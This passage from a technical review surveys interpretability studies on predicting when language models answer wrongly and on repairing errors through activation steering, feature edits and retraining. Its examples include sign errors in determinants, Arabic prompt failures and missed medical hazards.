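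Third, they generated five sets of prompts from different random seeds. In each set, GPT-2 failed on 75% to 93% of the prompts with keys, but the feature ranked first in only one set. This is weaker evidence against the feature than the ablation was, because the top ten features all separated failures from successes almost equally well. Small changes in the prompts could easily reorder them.

When Moghadasi and Ghaderi excluded prompts containing the word "keys", the number of features that differed significantly between failures and successes fell from 146 to five. Most of the features that had seemed to indicate failure were therefore indicating the presence of that word. The classifiers did predict outcomes on prompts they weren't trained on, but this was an easy test because those prompts used the same eight objects as the training prompts.

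The cause of the failures is still unknown. GPT-2 may continue "gave the keys to" with "the", as in "the keys to the house". The scoring accepts only the right name, so it would count this as a failure. Reading the 42 wrong answers would quickly show whether this happened.

### Predicting correctness from a known mechanism

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, started from the mechanism behind right answers. If a model normally solves a task by computing a certain intermediate value, an answer it gives without computing that value is probably wrong. They tested this mainly on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with five tasks. Their method, counterfactual simulation, has four steps:

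1. Write down a simple account of the task. In the two-name task, the answer depends on whether the right name comes first or second.
2. Find where the network represents this value. A search learns a set of directions, Q, such that copying the part of an activation that lies along them from one prompt to another changes the answer as the account predicts:

h(new) = (I − QᵀQ) h(receiving prompt) + QᵀQ h(source prompt)

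3. Given a new prompt, copy that part of its activation into several prompts that the model has already answered correctly.
4. Score the new answer by how often the outputs change in the way the account predicts.

Suppose the right name comes second in a new prompt. If nine of ten receiving prompts now give their own second name, the score is 0.9, and the model has probably answered the new prompt correctly. If only five do, the model has not clearly represented the position, and an error is more likely.

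Huang and colleagues compared this method with the model's confidence, measured from the probabilities of its output tokens, and with a probe trained on right and wrong answers. They then changed the prompts in ways that made the model less accurate but should not have affected the task. These are the AUCs for six of the ten changes, with the best of four confidence measures in each row:

| Change | Confidence | Probe at the last token of the prompt | Counterfactual simulation |
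|---|---|---|---|
| Price comparisons in another currency | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Two-name task with names in another language | 0.77 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Factual questions with different worked examples | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Factual questions in another language | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| MMLU questions with distracting text | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| Reworded instruction-following prompts | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.77 |

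Counterfactual simulation scored highest on eight of the ten changes. Its advantage appeared mainly on unfamiliar prompts. On price comparisons in the original currency, the probe scored higher, at 0.955 against 0.907. When the currency changed, the probe fell to 0.627, while the simulation fell only to 0.856. The probe had evidently learned something that accompanied errors in the original prompts but that the model doesn't use to compare prices.

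The method has practical limits. It checks an answer the model has already given, and it must rerun the model for every receiving prompt. It also requires an account of the task. For the two-name task, that account is a complete recipe for the right answer, so a program could mark the model's answer without looking inside the network. On MMLU and the instruction-following task, where researchers know only part of the mechanism, the method's advantage over confidence is just three or four points in the table. On unaltered MMLU questions, confidence was slightly better (0.810 against 0.785).

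A causal role isn't enough to make a representation predictive. Huang and colleagues found some representations in early layers that strongly controlled the answer but poorly predicted whether it was right. They suggest that the network computes the values in these representations easily, whether or not it goes on to answer correctly.

### Is the model's confidence enough?

On ordinary factual questions, a model's confidence can separate right answers from wrong ones better than a probe does. Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Without Correction*, gave 500 trivia questions to seven models with 117 million to 7 billion parameters. Confidence did better than the probe in all five models with at least 410 million parameters. For Qwen2.5-7B, the AUC was 0.752 for confidence and 0.671 for the probe, even though the probe's score was the best from five token positions.

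Roy and colleagues argue that probes are still useful because they can flag a question before the model writes anything. But the same pass through the network produces the probabilities for the first token, which already provide a simple measure of uncertainty. The probe is also less accurate that early, with an AUC of 0.630 for Qwen2.5-7B.

Two other studies found no clear advantage for activations. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that activations just before the answer in Gemma 3 27B predicted correctness with an AUC of 0.59, compared with 0.62 for calibrated confidence. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) used a probe to predict when models would be sensitive to misleading shortcuts in physics problems. The probe scored 0.033 higher than a fitted measure of output uncertainty, but the 95% interval for the difference ran from −0.074 to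 +0.141. The paper recommends this comparison as the default for probe studies. Many studies compare probes only with random directions or surface features of the text, which are easier to beat.

Activations may be more useful for narrower questions. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) reports that activations predicted which errors a model could correct, while signals from the model's outputs did not. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) found that probes could detect corrupted steps in a calculation that the model's stated confidence did not reveal. However, stated confidence is a different signal from token probabilities, and the paper warns that successfully reading an internal state does not mean successfully predicting behaviour.

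### Where a wrong minus sign comes from

A model's confidence can't be used to predict an error when the model is almost certain of the wrong answer. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (Agarwal, Tariq J. and Rajbhar, 2026) studies one error of this kind. Asked for a determinant, a number calculated from a square grid of numbers, Qwen2.5-72B answered 323 instead of 83 because it wrote a minus sign where a plus belonged. All the arithmetic after that was correct. When Phi-4, a Microsoft model with 14 billion parameters, made such errors, it gave the wrong sign a median lead of 17.8 logits over the right one, or odds of about 54 million to one.

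The researchers collected 3,253 solutions from five models, some with sign errors and some correct. Of these, 2,065 were for determinants and 1,188 used integration by parts, a calculus method that introduces a new minus sign at each application. They replayed each solution up to the sign in question and used the logit lens to measure, after every layer,

sign lead = logit of the sign the model wrote − logit of the other sign

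The lead peaked in the last quarter of the network for 70% to 100% of the errors, depending on the model and task. Most correct signs peaked there too, so a late peak does not indicate an error.

MLP layers near the end contribute most of the lead, in at least two ways. In Qwen, layers 75 and 78 push towards minus regardless of which sign the model is writing. On the plus signs that Qwen gets right, layer 77 pushes towards plus strongly enough to outweigh them. In Llama-3.3-70B, layer 79 strengthens whichever sign is already ahead, so the wrong sign must have been ahead before layer 79. The lens shows where the wrong sign becomes dominant, which is not necessarily where the mistake began.

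The researchers switched off attention heads one at a time and found none that carried the sign alone. No head they tested lowered the average lead by more than 0.46 logits or reversed a sign when switched off. The most promising head in Qwen lowered the lead by 0.17, and switching off every head in its layer corrected none of 147 errors. By contrast, removing the sign signal from five MLP layers together lowered Qwen's lead by 2.52. In Llama, on integration by parts, the same removal cut the lead from 14.61 to 7.52, while the best single layer accounted for 3.46. Several layers add to the lead in the same direction, so when any one part is removed, the others can largely make up for it.

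The result for attention is limited because the researchers tested at most a dozen candidate heads in each model, and only at the position where the sign appears. They would have missed a head that brought misleading information to an earlier position.

### Trying to reverse the sign

To change the sign, Agarwal and colleagues took the difference between the rows for "−" and "+" in the unembedding matrix, rescaled it and set its length to one. They called the result the sign direction, d. At the chosen layers they replaced the output h with

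h − α (h · d) d

If h has a component of 4 along d, α = 1 removes it and α = 3 turns it into −8. These are the shares of signs that changed in the determinant solutions at α = 3:

| Model | Wrong minus signs | Right minus signs | Right plus signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 39% | 59% | 10% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 34% | 63% | 79% |
| Phi-4-14B | 3% | 1% | 4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 35% | 95% | 0% |
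| Qwen2.5-72B | 28% | 42% | 0% |

The direction clearly affects the sign, since a random direction of the same size changed only one of 923 wrong minus signs across both tasks. But in every model except Phi-4, the intervention changed a larger share of the correct minus signs than of the wrong ones. It makes the model less likely to write a minus, whether or not the minus is correct. The success rates also slightly overstate how well the intervention works, because nine of Llama's 42 sign changes were harmful rather than corrective.

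Copying activations from correct solutions into failing ones repaired almost nothing. In the layers that always push towards minus, the activations were the same in both kinds of solution, so there was nothing useful to copy. Copying activations from failing solutions into correct ones broke 79 of 107 correct answers in Mistral.

Nearly every attempt to repair Phi-4's errors failed. The wrong answer's lead peaked late more consistently than in any other model, yet steering changed only 3% to 4% of the wrong minus signs. The signal was spread over about 15 layers, and removing the contributions of the top 15 lowered the lead by just 1.34 logits. Agarwal and colleagues had predicted this failure before they scored the new cases, and they conclude that locating a behaviour doesn't mean being able to steer it. However, their measure of location is coarse. It records only whether the lead peaks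 in the last quarter of the network, which is about ten layers in Phi-4, and a signal spread over 15 layers is not located precisely enough for a repair.

The researchers also scored the interventions at the sign itself. When the interventions were strong, full solutions often ended without a readable final answer, so there is little evidence that reversing the sign produces a correct solution.

### Strengthening weak features in Arabic

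Harrasse, Draye and colleagues had more success in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2026). They trained small models, with up to 178 million parameters, on five languages and studied prompts that the models completed correctly in English but not in another language. For one prompt, the correct completion was the opposite of "men". Attribution graphs showed two competing groups of features, one that promotes "women" and one that copies "men" from the prompt. In the model whose training text was 90% English, the group that promotes "women" was missing from the graph for the Arabic prompt.

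To repair a prompt, they added the features' directions v(i) to the residual stream:

v = α × Σ v(i)

They used a positive α for the group that promotes the answer and a negative α for the copying group. In every failing example they show, a suitable pair of α values produced the right answer. Strengthening a group that promotes "sports" also repaired the failure on an Arabic version of "Football, cycling, baseball are all".

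The failures fit the weak-signal explanation that Yang and colleagues proposed for failures on reworded prompts. The tokenizer splits Arabic words into more pieces than English words, and 89% of the Arabic pieces have no meaning on their own, compared with 58% in English. The early layers must first reassemble the words. The more a language's words were split, the weaker the connection from the prompt to the features that promote the answer (a correlation of −0.82).

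The Arabic repair worked partly because there was a right answer to strengthen, whereas in the sign study the wrong minus signs and the right ones depended on the same layers. But the Arabic test was also much easier to pass. The researchers chose features that promote the answer they wanted, then tried strengths of up to 30 in each direction to find the ones that worked best. With enough strength, features that promote "sports" will make a model write "sports" after almost anything. The test confirms what the features do, but it doesn't show that a fixed setting would repair other Arabic prompts without changing correct answers.

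### Counting what a repair breaks

An intervention that changes every prompt helps overall only if

(number of wrong answers × share fixed) > (number of right answers × share broken)

Right answers usually outnumber wrong ones, so a repair that breaks even a small share of the right ones can do more harm than good. Suppose Llama writes 1,000 minus signs in determinants, of which 50 are wrong. At the rates in the table, steering would change about 17 of the wrong signs and 900 of the right ones. A developer could instead steer only the signs flagged by the detector described earlier, which flags 60% of errors and 20% of right answers. That would change about 10 wrong signs and 180 right ones, so the harm would still far exceed the benefit.

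Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, counted both kinds of change in a medical task. Two models read 400 patient messages, 144 of which described a hazard needing attention. Qwen2.5-7B missed 79 of the hazards, although a probe on its activations separated hazardous from harmless messages with an AUC of 0.982. The results depended heavily on the method:

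| Method | Missed hazards fixed | Detected hazards lost |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B: suppress hazard-related concepts | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Steerling-8B: suppress random concepts | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Qwen2.5-7B: set 20 hazard-related SAE features to higher values | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Qwen2.5-7B: steer from missed towards detected hazards, low strength | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Qwen2.5-7B: the same, ten times as strong | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

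Steerling-8B is built to pass its computations through labelled concepts, yet suppressing random concepts fixed more errors than suppressing the relevant ones. Strong steering, shown in the last row, has the best results in the table, but the table covers only hazardous messages. A model that called every message urgent would fix all 79 errors and keep all 65 correct detections, so false alarms on the 256 harmless messages matter just as much. At low strength, steering along a random direction fixed seven errors, two more than steering along the chosen one.

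Basu and colleagues conclude that the model has near-perfect knowledge that current methods can't turn into better answers. The probe's score may overstate that knowledge, though. Doctors wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous messages for the study, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real messages from patients, so a probe that recognised only which set a message came from would have an AUC of about 0.83. The SAE result is also weak evidence against SAEs in general, because this one had about 1,455 features active at once, far too many to isolate individual concepts.

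A model may sometimes lack the knowledge needed to correct its answer. Roy and colleagues steered their seven models along the direction their probes had found, at six strengths, and corrected none of the wrong trivia answers. They changed only one layer and one position, so a broader intervention might do better. But if a model never learned who won a prize, pushing its activations towards "true" can't supply the name.

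A repair can also require information that users don't have. Hu and colleagues tried to correct Qwen3-32B's wrong answers to 27 reworded questions. They moved the output of one attention layer towards its value on the original version of each question, which corrected 13 of the answers. Moving it in random directions corrected none in 108 attempts. But calculating the change requires the original question, which the model already answers correctly, so a user who had that question could ask it directly.

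A warning can be useful even without a way to edit the activations. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* uses its probe to score several continuations and pick the best. If the detector flags a determinant as suspicious, the software could have the model recalculate it or pass the problem to an algebra program. Neither step changes answers the detector doesn't flag.

### Changing activations or changing the training

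Developers can test or undo an activation edit in minutes. Some edits, such as the one-neuron patch for repeated words in Llama 2, have few side effects. Suppressing the Bible-verse neurons reduced errors on decimals, but Transluce's figures provide little evidence about the effect on other tasks. An edit is most likely to be safe when the part it changes does little else, as with the entry for a glitch token.

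Correcting the training data or a reward removes the source of a behaviour, so nobody has to decide whether to intervene on each prompt. This suits failures like the language switching and the goblins, where developers had found a likely source in training. It is slower, usually requires access that outsiders lack, and can't fix a model already in use until the developer retrains or replaces it.

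In Harrasse and colleagues' models, the features that promote "women" were missing from the Arabic graph when 90% of the training text was English, but present when the share was 50%. Training on more balanced data therefore achieved what the researchers had otherwise done by hand for one prompt. A gap between languages remained because the tokenizer still split Arabic words into meaningless pieces. Further training on a single language made the early layers better at assembling words in Arabic and German, but worse in Chinese.

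Correcting the chat data would probably not be enough to fix the sign errors, because the bias towards minus is present before chat training. Agarwal and colleagues tested the base version of Qwen2.5-72B on 49 short calculations and found that layer 78 pushed towards minus by 3.44 logits when the model was writing a minus, and by 1.23 when it was writing a plus. In the chat version, the figures were 4.82 and 1.99. The researchers suspect that the bias comes from ordinary mathematical writing, which marks negative numbers with a sign but leaves positive ones unmarked, though they haven't measured this in the training text. They propose retraining only the layers responsible, then checking the result on correct and incorrect plus and minus signs. Retraining could in principle teach those layers to distinguish wrong minuses from right ones, which subtracting a fixed direction cannot do.
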